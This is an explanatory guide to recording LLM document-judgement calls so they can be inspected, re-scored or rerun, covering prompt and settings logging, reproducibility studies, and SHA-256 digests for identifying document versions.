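# Replayable Offline Records of AI Reasoning

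## What a replayable record is and what it allows

Researchers, companies and public bodies use large language models to read documents and return judgements about them: whether a review is favourable, whether a contract contains a certain clause, how well someone has written a technical requirement. Each judgement is a *reading*, like a measurement in which the document is the thing measured and the model and its prompt are the instrument. A *record* is everything stored about the one generation that produced the reading. A record is replayable if it is complete enough for someone else to check months later how the reading came about, score the output by a different rule, or put the same request to a model again. Much of this work can happen offline, with no connection to the original model.

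Often the only record kept of an evaluation is its score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model with two published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge: 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that sends the questions and marks the answers. A reader with only the two scores cannot tell whether the lower one reflects a weaker model or a different way of asking the questions.

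The problem is common in published research. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Eight papers did not name the model, 50 reported their prompts, and 29 gave the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. Eighteen studies used OpenAI models and seemed to come with usable code and data, but the team could run only five and fully reproduced none. One of the five, on translating computer code between languages, had reported a success rate of 79.9% for translations from Python, while the team's 15 repetitions gave roughly 46% to 55%. The gap could be due to the model, since the original paper did not say which version of GPT-4 it used, or to the environment in which the translated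 programs ran, which the team had to rebuild. Scoring the original translations again in the rebuilt environment would distinguish between these explanations.

*LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a literature review, found that authors now widely report the model version but still report prompts, settings and validation inconsistently.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical project, a research group follows 40 companies, each of which publishes a policy. Every week a script fetches the policies and asks a language model about each one, "Does this document commit its author to an outside audit?" The model must answer yes or no. Since the answer can vary, the script makes the same request five times for each policy, with the same prompt and settings. Each of the five generations is called a *draw* and gets its own record, which makes 200 records a week, or 10,400 a year.

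Suppose one policy gets five yes answers one week and two the next. The company may have rewritten its policy, the provider may have changed the model, someone in the group may have edited the prompt, or the difference may be chance. The group cannot tell which from a spreadsheet that records only the two totals.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

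The *temperature* sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates and have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, halving the temperature raises "yes" to about 94%, and doubling it lowers "yes" to about 67%. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, so in theory the output should be deterministic, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). In practice identical requests can still give different texts, partly because of how servers round numbers and group requests.

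Models also change over time. A *snapshot* is a dated, named version of a model. Panossian used two in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. OpenAI promises not to change a snapshot in ways that would affect its outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown to what extent it keeps this promise.

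The provider of a *hosted* model runs it on its own servers, where users send requests over the internet, and can alter or withdraw the service. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it. Many people also use open-weight models through a host, and they depend on that host unless they have a copy running elsewhere.

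### The parts of a record

The *resolved prompt* is the complete input sent to the model, with every template filled in. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) includes a template that another team used to have Llama 2 judge software requirements. The template has slots for a quality, its definition, a description of the project and the requirement to be judged, and the model must answer "yes" or "no". Someone who keeps only the template loses the text that filled those four slots. Many systems also separate a system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, from a user prompt, which contains the material to judge. The resolved prompt includes both.

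The *output* is the exact text the model returned. A *parser* is code that turns this text into a label or a score. A *grader* is a person, program or second model that scores a stored output. Some models generate a *reasoning trace* before the answer. The record should include this trace too, though providers may release it only as a summary or an encrypted block.

A *document digest* identifies the exact version of the policy that the model read. It is a fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from the document's bytes, not a summary of the contents. The *settings* include the model snapshot, the temperature, the output length limit and anything else the user configured. They are recorded with the date of the request, because a provider can serve different versions of a model under the same name.

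### Four uses, from reading to rerunning

A record can serve four purposes, listed here roughly in order of what they demand.

| Use | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the record | The stored record and someone to read it | What the model received and returned, and whether something went visibly wrong |
| Re-analysis | The full output of every draw, and a parser or grader | Whether the label follows from the output, and how far a result depends on the scoring rule |
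| Rerun on the same snapshot | The resolved prompt with the document's text, all settings, and continued access to the snapshot | How much the readings vary, and whether the old result lies within that variation |
| Rerun on another model | The resolved prompt with the document's text, and access to a second model | Whether the conclusion depends on the choice of model |

*Inspection* needs the least equipment and catches some of the largest errors. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book of measurements, Verma (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 mathematics problems and changed only the limit on output length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Anyone who reads the eight-token outputs can see that the answers break off after a few words, whereas the score alone suggests that the model cannot do arithmetic.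 Baltes and colleagues compare such logs to the interview transcripts that qualitative researchers report, which have to preserve what a person said because the same person may answer the same question differently two months later.

Inspecting a record cannot recover information that was never logged. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), Sarkar withdraws an earlier finding that the models of two developers were "structurally inaccessible". His software gave up on any request after 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure, so a slow model and an inaccessible one would have left the same entry. The provider had since retired the models, so he could no longer establish the cause.

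*Re-analysis* means parsing, scoring or searching the stored records again without calling the original model. In another of Verma's experiments, three parsers extracted answers from byte-identical stored outputs. Accuracy was 90.37% with a parser that took the last number in each response, 87.87% with one that accepted only a number after a fixed marker, and 54.59% with a looser one that often picked up intermediate steps. A group that had kept only the third score could not have discovered that the model's responses contained most of the missing answers.

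Stored outputs can also be analyzed after access to the model is lost. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar measured how eight open models listed the rules and conditions in a set of prompts. By 17 August the host had withdrawn four of the eight, so half of his ranking could no longer be checked by rerunning the models there, although copies of the weights may exist elsewhere. But he had kept 293 raw outputs, from which he could still work out how the answers varied and, by comparing them with the marked structure of the prompts, how often they were right.

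A *rerun on the same snapshot* requires everything that went into the first request. A record that stores only a policy's digest is not enough unless a copy of the policy's text survives somewhere. The rerun must also include enough draws, because a single new answer is little evidence about the old one. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated a study on finding security flaws in code, they ran one snapshot 30 times under one configuration. Precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, ranged from 50% to 82%. The original figure of 75.2% is well within that range, but the range is so wide that many other figures would be too.

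If the snapshot is no longer available, researchers can still do a *rerun on another model*. This tests the conclusion but leaves open whether the first model gave the answers attributed to it. Angermeir's team had to use this approach for a study of code summaries that had used an unspecified version of GPT-3.5. On the version the team chose, the study's method still slightly beat the baseline for Java but did worse than the baseline for Python and PHP. The team suspected that a newer version needed different prompts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports that choices such as the model or the phrasing of a prompt can shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Disagreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that the first reading was wrong. Agreement is more informative, though two models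 can make the same error.

### What counts as reproducing a reading

The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible when a different team gets it with the same measuring system, and replicable when a different team gets it with a different measuring system. Angermeir and colleagues found that repeating a study on a commercial model fits neither definition well, since the model may have changed in the meantime. Stating what has to match is more useful. Verma distinguishes identical tokens, a task result within a set tolerance, and stable statistics over repeated runs. For readings of documents, these become the same text, the same label and the same distribution of labels.

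Requiring a replay to produce *the same text* is the strictest standard. It matters to someone tracing a software fault or conducting a forensic audit, where a later step may depend on the exact wording. For most other purposes it is stricter than necessary. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each, with settings meant to remove all variation, and measured agreement separately for the raw text and the parsed answer. No model had repeatable accuracy on every task, and identical text was even rarer.

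A label can stay the same when the text changes. When Verma switched on a server feature that reuses earlier computation, the text changed on 34% to 47% of mathematics problems, depending on the model. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the answers went from right to wrong, but others went from wrong to right, so average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. The average may be enough for a survey of 40 policies, but a company that disputes its own result will care about the individual label.

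*The same distribution* means the proportions of yes and no stay stable over many draws. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of answering yes about one ambiguous policy, the draws are independent, and nothing changes from week to week. Two single draws give the same label 68% of the time. The majority of five draws matches from week to week 89% of the time, but the exact number of yes answers matches only 32% of the time. In about 6% of weeks, two or fewer of the five answers will be yes. If all 40 policies were this ambiguous, chance alone would produce about two such results every week, so the fall from five to two in the invented project may not reflect a real change.

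Forcing the model to give one fixed answer would hide this variation without removing the ambiguity. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to deterministic output because a single repeatable answer can look settled even when a substantial part of the probability lies on conflicting answers. The distribution of answers also depends on the prompt. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that labels shifted even between prompts with the same meaning, especially in interpretive tasks, and therefore recommends treating a model's labels as a distribution.

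A reading can pass any of these tests and still be wrong. A model produces a likely continuation of the text, and Fang and colleagues warn that the most likely label is not necessarily the correct one. Sarkar compared two models from the developer Mistral against known answers. The larger model was slightly more consistent from run to run, but it found 84% of the marked items, while the smaller found 94%. In the invented project, a policy might say that the company "may invite outside experts to review its practices", which commits the company to nothing. A model could misclassify this as a commitment and answer yes in all five draws every week. After a year, the group would hold 260 records with the same wrong answer.

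## What to record for each generation

In the invented project, a reading starts when the script puts a company's policy into a prompt and ends when a parser turns the model's answer into yes or no. In between, a client library packages the request, a provider picks a server, and the server may fail, refuse or cut the answer short. Any of these steps can cause a later shift in the readings, so the record should cover all of them.

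The JSON record below (JSON is a plain-text format of named fields) describes the third of five draws for one policy. The policy is two sentences long so that the whole prompt fits. All names and values, including the document digest, are fictitious.

```json
{
  "record_id": "2026-w37-policy-17-draw-3",
  "document": {
    "id": "policy-17",
    "sha256": "9b1f6c02e7d84a35b0c96f1e2a7d5384c1e80f37ab429d66f05b7e13d8c2a49f"
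  },
  "request": {
    "template_version": "audit-question-v4",
    "system_prompt": "You classify company policies. Answer with one word, yes or no.",
    "user_prompt": "Does this document commit its author to an outside audit?\n\nDOCUMENT:\nWe review our AI systems every year. We may invite outside experts to review our practices.",
    "tools": [],
    "model_requested": "example-model",
    "temperature": 1.0,
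    "max_output_tokens": 500,
    "not_sent": ["top_p", "seed"]
  },
  "service": {
    "provider": "example-host",
    "model_reported": "example-model-2026-03-05",
    "system_fingerprint": "fp_31b7",
    "unknown": ["engine", "engine_version", "quantization"]
  },
  "software": {
    "script_version": "7d1e0c4",
    "client_library": "example-client 2.4.1"
  },
  "call": {
    "draw": 3,
    "sent_at": "2026-09-07T06:14:09Z",
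    "received_at": "2026-09-07T06:14:15Z",
    "timeout_seconds": 60,
    "attempts": [
      {"request_id": "req_a81", "http_status": 503},
      {"request_id": "req_a94", "http_status": 200}
    ],
    "response_id": "resp_5c20",
    "from_response_cache": false
  },
  "response": {
    "raw_output": "No.",
    "stop_reason": "finished",
    "refusal": false,
    "error": null,
    "reasoning_trace": "withheld_by_provider",
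    "input_tokens": 62,
    "cached_input_tokens": 0,
    "output_tokens": 41,
    "raw_call_file": "raw/req_a94.json"
  },
  "reading": {
    "parser_version": "yes-no-parser 1.2",
    "label": "no"
  }
}
```

### The request

Without the resolved prompt, nobody can establish what text the model received. Many projects keep the template and the values that filled it, and plan to recombine them when needed. That works only if the code that joins them still behaves the same way. Suppose the group's script cuts every policy off after 20,000 characters, and a programmer later raises the limit to 50,000. If one company's audit clause starts at character 30,000, the reconstructed prompts will include a clause that the model never received. "No" answers that were right for the original text will then look like mistakes.

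Baltes and colleagues cite a finding that a prompt's formatting can by itself shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They ask researchers to publish templates with filled-in examples and to state details such as whether they preserved whitespace. Fang and colleagues consider the final template alone insufficient because researchers tend to revise their prompts repeatedly, and they recommend a log of the actual requests. The template's version number is still worth storing because it lets the group find all the readings that used one wording.

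Some of the text in a prompt may come from neither the template nor its variables. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured the effect of one such addition. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, each with a fixed set of ten search results. In some runs, the software inserted a one-sentence "memory" about the user in a hidden message before the question. When the memory named a publisher that the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect. Someone who had stored only the question and the search results could not explain why the citations changed.

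Hagar ran this experiment on TRACE, a framework for testing agents, which are systems where a model calls tools such as web search and continues with the results. TRACE logs the complete context before each model call and the serialized request, which is the exact message sent to the provider. It turns off the automatic loading of instruction files from the researcher's computer because these files could otherwise enter the prompt unnoticed.

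For agents, the request also includes *tool definitions*: the name, description and parameters of each tool the model may call. Baltes and colleagues note that the wording of the descriptions and even the order of the tools affect which tool the model selects. Without the definitions, a reader can't tell from the record why an agent ignored a tool, or whether it had the tool at all. The definitions can be long. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) show a call with 487 tool definitions and 113,467 input tokens, to which the model replied with 38 tokens. The policy script uses no tools, which its record shows with an empty list.

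### The model and its host

The script requests "example-model", a general name that the provider can point at a new snapshot at any time. The response includes the name of the snapshot that produced it. The group needs both names to check whether a drop in yes answers coincides with a change of model. Batzner and colleagues describe a log in which the requested model is gpt-4o-mini and the more exact name, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, appears only with the individual responses. TRACE stores both names for each run. According to *Reproducibility and cost*, the R package LLMR stores the reported name with every call.

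Some OpenAI responses also include a *system fingerprint*, a code for the configuration of the provider's servers. According to Baltes and colleagues, a new fingerprint reveals a change, but nobody can request an old one. The fingerprint can therefore help a later team date a change but not restore the earlier setup. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can do better by recording a checksum of the weights and the *quantization*, the rounding of the weights to fewer bits to save memory.

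The same weights can produce different outputs on different hosts, or under different versions of the *inference engine*, the program that loads the weights and generates tokens. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results, question by question, with the official records of HELM, an evaluation framework. On one benchmark, the official outputs of the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new outputs contained text and scored slightly higher. They attribute this difference to how the models were served, but warn that comparing records cannot always identify the exact cause when the serving details are missing.

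Published evaluation results usually omit the platform and generation settings. The *Every Eval Ever* database collects published results for 22,235 models, and over 98% of the results do not identify the platform that ran the model. Large sources dominate that figure, but when each of the 31 source formats counts equally, an average of only 27% of results include the platform, and 23% each include the temperature and the output limit. Most of the results come from papers and leaderboards, so these percentages measure what evaluators published, and some evaluators may have kept better records privately.

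The record also needs a field for the evaluation software, or harness. *Every Eval Ever* keeps both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, as valid results and shows in the metadata that they came from different harnesses. In the policy project, the script and the client library serve as the harness, and the sample record gives a version for each.

### Settings, including the unknown ones

The sampling settings determine how much variation to expect between draws. Without a record of them, the group cannot judge whether a change from five yes answers to two is surprising. The main settings are the temperature, the output limit, any text that makes the model stop, and the *seed*, a number that initializes the random choices so that they are similar across repeated requests. Baltes and colleagues report that OpenAI promises only "(mostly) consistent output" for a fixed seed, so recording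 the seed does not guarantee that a rerun will match.

If the script does not send a setting, the provider applies a default, which it may later change. Baltes and colleagues therefore recommend reporting default values too. If the provider does not publish a default, the record should mark the value as unknown rather than leave it blank, because people and programs tend to fill in blanks. Suppose a model run at temperature 1 has an 80% chance of answering yes to a question about a policy, but the record leaves the temperature blank. A reader who assumes a temperature of zero will expect the same answer every time and take a single no as a sign that something changed, even though one draw in five should be a no. A program that loads old records can make the same mistake by inserting its own current default.

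The sample record has two lists for this purpose: "not_sent" for settings that the script left to the provider, and "unknown" for facts about the service that the group could not discover. Under a similar rule, *Every Eval Ever* omits an unknown setting and records that it is absent.

A recorded value can also be wrong if it comes from the wrong place. The sample logging code from Fang and colleagues takes the temperature from the program's configuration and hardcodes the provider's name. If someone moves the project to another host and forgets to edit that line, every new record will name the old provider. Copying the values from the request sent and the response received is safer. Gretz and colleagues do this with a gateway, a program between the agent and the model that records each call as it passes over the network.

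### Times, identifiers and cached answers

Baltes and colleagues require the date of a study, but the record of a series of readings should include the time of each call. If the script works through the companies in alphabetical order and the provider replaces the model halfway through the run, only the companies late in the alphabet will get different readings. The call times would reveal this pattern. Hagar's framework reduces the risk by running the experimental conditions in random order, so a change in the model is unlikely to affect only one of them.

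A *request identifier* lets the provider's staff find a particular call in their logs. A *response identifier* can reveal that an old answer has been recorded as a new draw. This can happen when programmers use a *response cache*, which stores each answer and returns it whenever the program sends an identical request. They often do this to save money during testing. Repeated draws use identical requests, so with the cache on, the model answers once and the script stores that answer five times for five draws. If the model has an 80% chance of answering yes, five real draws agree only 33% of the time, but cached draws always agree, which makes an ambiguous policy look clear.

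A cache that persists from week to week does more damage, because an unchanged policy produces the same request and the script keeps receiving the first week's answer even after the provider has changed the model. The group can detect this from repeated response identifiers, if the cache stores them with the answers, or from replies that arrive within milliseconds, but not from the labels. The group should turn the cache off for repeated draws or make it treat each draw in each week as a separate request. It should also record whether each answer came from the cache.

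With *prompt caching*, the provider reuses its computation for the opening of a prompt that many requests share, but still generates a new answer. LLMR reports how many input tokens came from such a cache. This number is worth keeping because Verma found that this kind of reuse can change the output text.

Restarted jobs can also duplicate draws. *Log Files*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation framework Inspect, explains that retrying an interrupted job writes a new log that reuses the completed samples from the old one. This avoids repeating work, but anyone who pools the two logs will count those samples twice unless they compare identifiers.

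### The response, including failures

The record should include the exact output, saved before any code trims or interprets it. It should also include the *stop reason*, which shows whether the model finished, reached the output limit or stopped for some other reason. According to LLMR's documentation, a reasoning model with a low output limit can use up all its tokens on hidden reasoning and return an empty reply. If the group's parser treats everything except "yes" as "no", it will turn that empty reply into a reading that the policy contains no commitment. The group can use the stop reason to find such cases and raise the limit. The group should also note in the record when the provider withholds the reasoning trace.

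Refusals and errors should have their own records. Suppose a model answers yes three times and refuses twice, and the script discards the refusals and asks again until it has five answers. If the extra answers are also yes, the result looks the same as it would for a policy on which the model never refused. Inspect counts refusals during a run and can also log each one as a warning.

Timeouts can distort a sample in a similar way, because a long policy may take longer to process and so time out more often than a short one. Sarkar's log mixed timeouts with connection failures, so the sample record distinguishes them by giving the time limit and the status of every attempt. Here the first attempt failed with status 503 (service unavailable) and the second succeeded. Inspect keeps the identifier and status of each attempt for several major providers, except for batched requests.

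By default, however, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. Its logs still contain the input, output and score of every sample. A few raw calls are enough to confirm that the requests have the right format, but they won't show a problem that starts later, such as a client library update that drops a setting in the middle of a series. Inspect has an option to keep every raw call. The default saves a lot of space for agents that send over 100,000 tokens at a time, but the policy project makes only 10,400 calls a year. At 40 kilobytes each, they would take up about 400 megabytes, so the group has little reason to discard any.

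### From output to label

When a label changes, the group needs the parser's version to tell whether the model's response changed or the parser handled the same response differently. The choice of parser can matter as much as it did in Verma's experiment, so the label should never replace the raw response. The sample code from Fang and colleagues stores the parsed score and the model's stated reasons but not the raw response, so no one could check whether the parser mishandled an unusual answer.

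If a second model acts as grader, its call needs a complete record too. Gretz and colleagues released agent logs that include tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which a model decides the score, but they left out the grader's calls. Readers can see everything the agent did and its score, but they can't check how the grader arrived at that score.

### What current tools and guidelines cover

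*Every Eval Ever* divides its metadata into five blocks: the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, the scores and their meaning, and data on individual questions. The fifth block, which can contain prompts and outputs, is optional. Batzner and colleagues deliberately accept incomplete entries because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. This suits a database for comparing published scores, but a valid entry can contain nothing that a later team could parse again.

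The Exgentic traces, the agent logs from Gretz and colleagues, contain far more text. They cover 10,056 sessions with 241,674 model calls, and the record of each call includes the complete input and output, tool definitions, settings, token counts and times. The team collected them to test servers under realistic load, which requires resending the recorded requests. None of the five other formats they examined keeps enough structured content to resend requests word for word. One replaces the messages with hashes, and another leaves out what the user wrote. The Exgentic release excludes failed retries, so readers cannot tell from it how often calls failed.

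| Source | Request | Model and settings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batzner and colleagues: *Every Eval Ever* | Prompts optional | Model required; host and settings where known | Scores required; outputs optional |
| Hagar: TRACE | Full context and serialized request for every call | Requested and reported model; full configuration | Outputs, tool calls and changes to files |
| Gretz and colleagues: Exgentic traces | Full messages and tool definitions for every call | Model and request settings | Full outputs, stop reasons and times; no failed retries |
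| UK AISI: Inspect's default | Input of every sample; raw request for a few calls and all errors | Model and settings for the run | Output of every sample; raw response for a few calls and all errors |
| Baltes and colleagues: guidelines | Prompts required | Version, chosen settings and date required; defaults and fingerprints recommended | Full logs recommended in most cases |

The guidelines from Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report their prompts, with exceptions for confidential material. They mostly recommend, rather than require, full logs with the model's responses, but studies of how people use commercial tools must provide these logs unless privacy or confidentiality prevents it. When a model is used to read documents, it is at least as important to preserve the responses as the prompts. A team can sometimes reconstruct a lost prompt from old code and saved documents,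 but no one can recover a lost response once the provider has retired a model that nobody else can run.

### A minimum and a full list

The minimum fields below are enough to parse an output again, recognize a duplicate draw and attempt a rerun. The additional fields mainly help explain differences found later. Recording them takes little effort if the software does it automatically, and most can't be recovered afterward. An old record that lacks some of the minimum fields is still worth keeping, with the missing fields marked as unknown.

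| Step | Minimum | The full list adds |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Name and digest | Source address and time of download |
| Request | Resolved prompt, with system prompt and tool definitions | Template version; request exactly as sent, without access keys |
| Model and host | Model requested, model reported, provider | System fingerprint; engine and version; checksum and quantization of a local copy |
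| Software | Script version | Versions of the client library and any evaluation harness |
| Settings | Every setting sent; a list of those not sent or unknown | Default values, where the provider publishes them |
| Call | Draw number, time sent, response identifier, whether the answer came from a response cache | Time received; time limit; identifier and status of every attempt; cached input tokens |
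| Response | Exact output; reasoning trace or a note of its absence; stop reason; any refusal or error | Complete response as received; token counts |
| Label | Parser version and parsed label | Parser code; a full record of any grader's call |

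## Identifying the document with a digest

When a company rewrites a policy, the name and usually the web address stay the same, but the digest changes, so the group can use it to tell versions apart. If the readings of a policy shift from one week to the next, comparing the two weeks' digests is the quickest way to check whether a change in the document could have caused the shift.

### How a hash function works

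The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). SHA-256 pads the input, splits it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in order into a running 256-bit value. The value after the last block is the digest. Programs usually display it as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), each standing for four bits.

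Programmers can test their software against published values. NIST's *NSRL Test Data* includes the first three below, and the Chromium browser project lists the fourth among its test files. The spaces are only there to make the values easier to read.

| Input | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| The three letters "abc" | ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad |
| A certain string of 56 letters that begins "abcdbcde" | 248d6a61 d20638b8 e5c02693 0c3e6039 a33ce459 64ff2167 f6ecedd4 19db06c1 |
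| The letter "a" a million times | cdc76e5c 9914fb92 81a1c7e2 84d73e67 f1809a48 a497200e 046d39cc c7112cd0 |
| Nothing at all | e3b0c442 98fc1c14 9afbf4c8 996fb924 27ae41e4 649b934c a495991b 7852b855 |

The same bytes give the same digest on every computer, and any change to the bytes almost certainly gives a different one. NIST considers it computationally infeasible to find two different texts that share a digest, or to find a text that matches a given digest, although some texts must share one because there are more possible texts than digests. If digests behave like random numbers, the chance that any two of 10,400 different texts share one by accident is below one in 10^69.

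Correcting a comma and deleting an audit clause both produce a digest unrelated to the original, so comparing digests doesn't reveal how large a change was. Someone still has to compare the texts to find out what changed.

It helps to recognize the digest of an empty input. If that digest appears in the log, a program has extracted no text from a file, perhaps because the file is a scan. If several companies' policies suddenly share one digest, the script has probably saved the same error page for all of them.

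Many older archives use SHA-1, which has a shorter digest. Attackers can construct two different messages with the same SHA-1 value, so the function can still reveal accidental damage but may not reveal a swap by someone who prepared both versions. NIST plans to end the use of SHA-1 for protecting data by 31 December 2030, though people may still need it to check older material. A new project should use SHA-256 and store the function's name with each digest.

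### Three forms of one document

"The document" can mean the file the script fetched, the text a program extracted from that file, or the passage that reached the model after the script cut the text or searched it for relevant parts. Each form has different bytes and therefore its own digest. The sample record has only one digest field, which is ambiguous unless the group states which form it covers.

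Suppose one company publishes its policy on a web page beside an advertisement that changes from one week to the next. The file's digest changes with the advertisement, but the extraction program discards the advertisement, so the extracted text and its digest stay the same. If the answers have moved from five yes to two, the analyst can rule out the policy's wording as the cause and look at the model, the prompt or chance. This works only if the program removes the whole advertisement. If some of it remains in the text, the text's digest changes too, as it should, because the model has received different input.

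Another company publishes a PDF file in two columns. The group's old extraction program read straight across both columns, which broke up the sentence about an outside audit. A new version reads one column at a time. The company's file and its digest stay the same, but the extracted text's digest changes, and the answers may change from no to yes. Without the file's digest, the group might report that the company had made a new commitment.

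The third digest can change alone, for example when a programmer raises the limit on a policy's length and the model receives more of the same text. It can also change when modified search software selects different paragraphs.

| File | Extracted text | Passage sent | What probably happened | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The document and its processing did not change | Check the prompt, settings and model, and allow for chance |
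| Changed | Same | Same | Only material outside the text changed, such as an advertisement | Same as above |
| Same | Changed | Changed | The extraction program changed | Compare the outputs of both versions on the stored file |
| Same | Same | Changed | The rule for cutting or searching the text changed | Compare the two passages |
| Changed | Changed | Same | The company edited a part that the model did not receive | Check whether the edit bears on the question |
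| Changed | Changed | Changed | The company edited the policy, or several other things changed at once | Run the old extraction program on the new file |

The last pattern is ambiguous because a new advertisement and a new extraction program in the same week would produce it even if the policy stayed the same. The group can check by running the old program on the new file. If it extracts the old text, the policy's wording has not changed. To run this test, the group needs a record of which version of the program it used and a working copy of that version.

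The digest of a web page changes so often that a new digest is weak evidence of an edit. For *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days. Archived pages are supposed to stay fixed, but 88.45% of them produced more than one digest, and about one in six of those produced a different digest every time. Each digest covered the page and its images, style sheets and scripts, so a change in any of the 201 images on one NASA page would have changed that page's digest. The banners that archives add and the links they rewrite can also change the digest. A script that hashes only a page's main HTML file avoids some of these causes, but a live page's digest can also change because of new advertisements or news items.

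Compression can also change a file's digest. According to Aturban and colleagues, the Internet Archive's digests of page contents depend on whether the archiving tool received the page compressed, so two copies of the same page can have different digests. The policy script should decompress each file before hashing it, and the group should document this step.

### Normalization

Two texts can look identical on screen but contain different bytes. Windows programs often end each line with two characters, a carriage return and a line feed, while Linux programs use only a line feed. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows é to be written as one character or as a plain e followed by a combining accent. In UTF-8, the first form has the bytes c3 a9 and the second has 65 cc 81. If the group moves its extraction program to another computer, the digests of many texts could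 change even though every word is the same.

*Normalization* converts such variants to one form before hashing. The group could turn every line ending into a line feed and apply NFC, a standard Unicode form that represents é as a single character. The normalized digest helps find texts with the same wording. The group should also keep the exact digest, because the model received the exact bytes and even small formatting differences can affect its answer.

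The record must also identify the normalization rule. Suppose the group decides in March to remove spaces at the ends of lines as well. Most of the 40 normalized digests might change in the same week, as if most of the companies had rewritten their policies. An analyst who knows that the rule changed can apply the new rule to the old texts and compare the results.

JSON data needs a rule of its own, because programs can write the same data with different spacing, number formats and order of fields. This matters if a website delivers its documents as JSON, or if the group wants a digest of the settings. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a scheme that removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name, writes numbers in a fixed format and encodes the result in UTF-8. It would convert two of the settings from the sample record as follows:

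```json
{ "temperature": 1.0, "max_output_tokens": 500 }

{"max_output_tokens":500,"temperature":1}
```

The scheme leaves text strings unchanged, so the two forms of é still give different digests. It also requires numbers to fit a common computer format that cannot represent every long integer exactly. A program that reads the document numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 in this format stores the same value for both, so inputs that differ only in that number get the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings.

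Hashing each part of a request separately is better than hashing the parts together. localLLM's *Reproducible Output* describes an R package that computes one SHA-256 digest from the model's name, the prompt and the settings. Two researchers can compare digests to confirm that they ran the same configuration, but if the digests differ, they cannot tell from them whether the cause was a different model, one changed word in the prompt or a different output limit.

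### Keeping the text as well

A digest is enough to check a text but not to restore it. If the group kept only digests and a company then replaced its policy, the group could verify a copy someone else had saved but could not recover the old wording on its own. A web archive may have the page, but its software may have altered the copy enough to change its digest.

A copy without an independent digest can also be a problem. Aturban and colleagues recount the case of an American television host who claimed in 2018 that someone had tampered with her old blog, its archived copies or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages, but its case would have been stronger if an independent service could have verified that the posts had not changed. A digest in the same folder as the text gives little protection against someone who can replace both, so some logs link their digests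 in a chain.

A simple way to store the texts is to name each file by its digest. When the script fetches a policy, it computes the digest and checks whether the store already has a file with that name. If not, it saves the policy under that name. In either case, it writes the digest into the record. Anyone who later opens the file can recompute the digest, and if the result differs from the name, the file has been damaged or altered.

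The script fetches 2,080 policies a year. If each company revises its policy twice and nothing else in the files changes, the store will contain only 120 files, which saves some disk space. This also helps with analysis, because if one version stays in place for 26 weeks, a search for its digest returns 130 draws on identical text. Any variation among those draws must come from something other than the text.

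The extracted texts can go into the same store under their own digests. For each text, the group needs a short entry with the digest of the source file, the version of the extraction program and the digest of the text. A corrected text has different bytes, so it gets a new digest, and the earlier version remains available for the readings that used it.

### Web archive formats

Web archives have long used a similar system. *The WARC Format 1.0*, from the IIPC, a consortium of national libraries and other archives, defines a file format that stores web pages with details of how a program collected them. A record of a server's response can have two digests. The *block digest* covers the whole response, including headers such as the time, so it may change with every fetch. The *payload digest* covers only the page or file the server sent, so it is better for detecting a new version of a policy.

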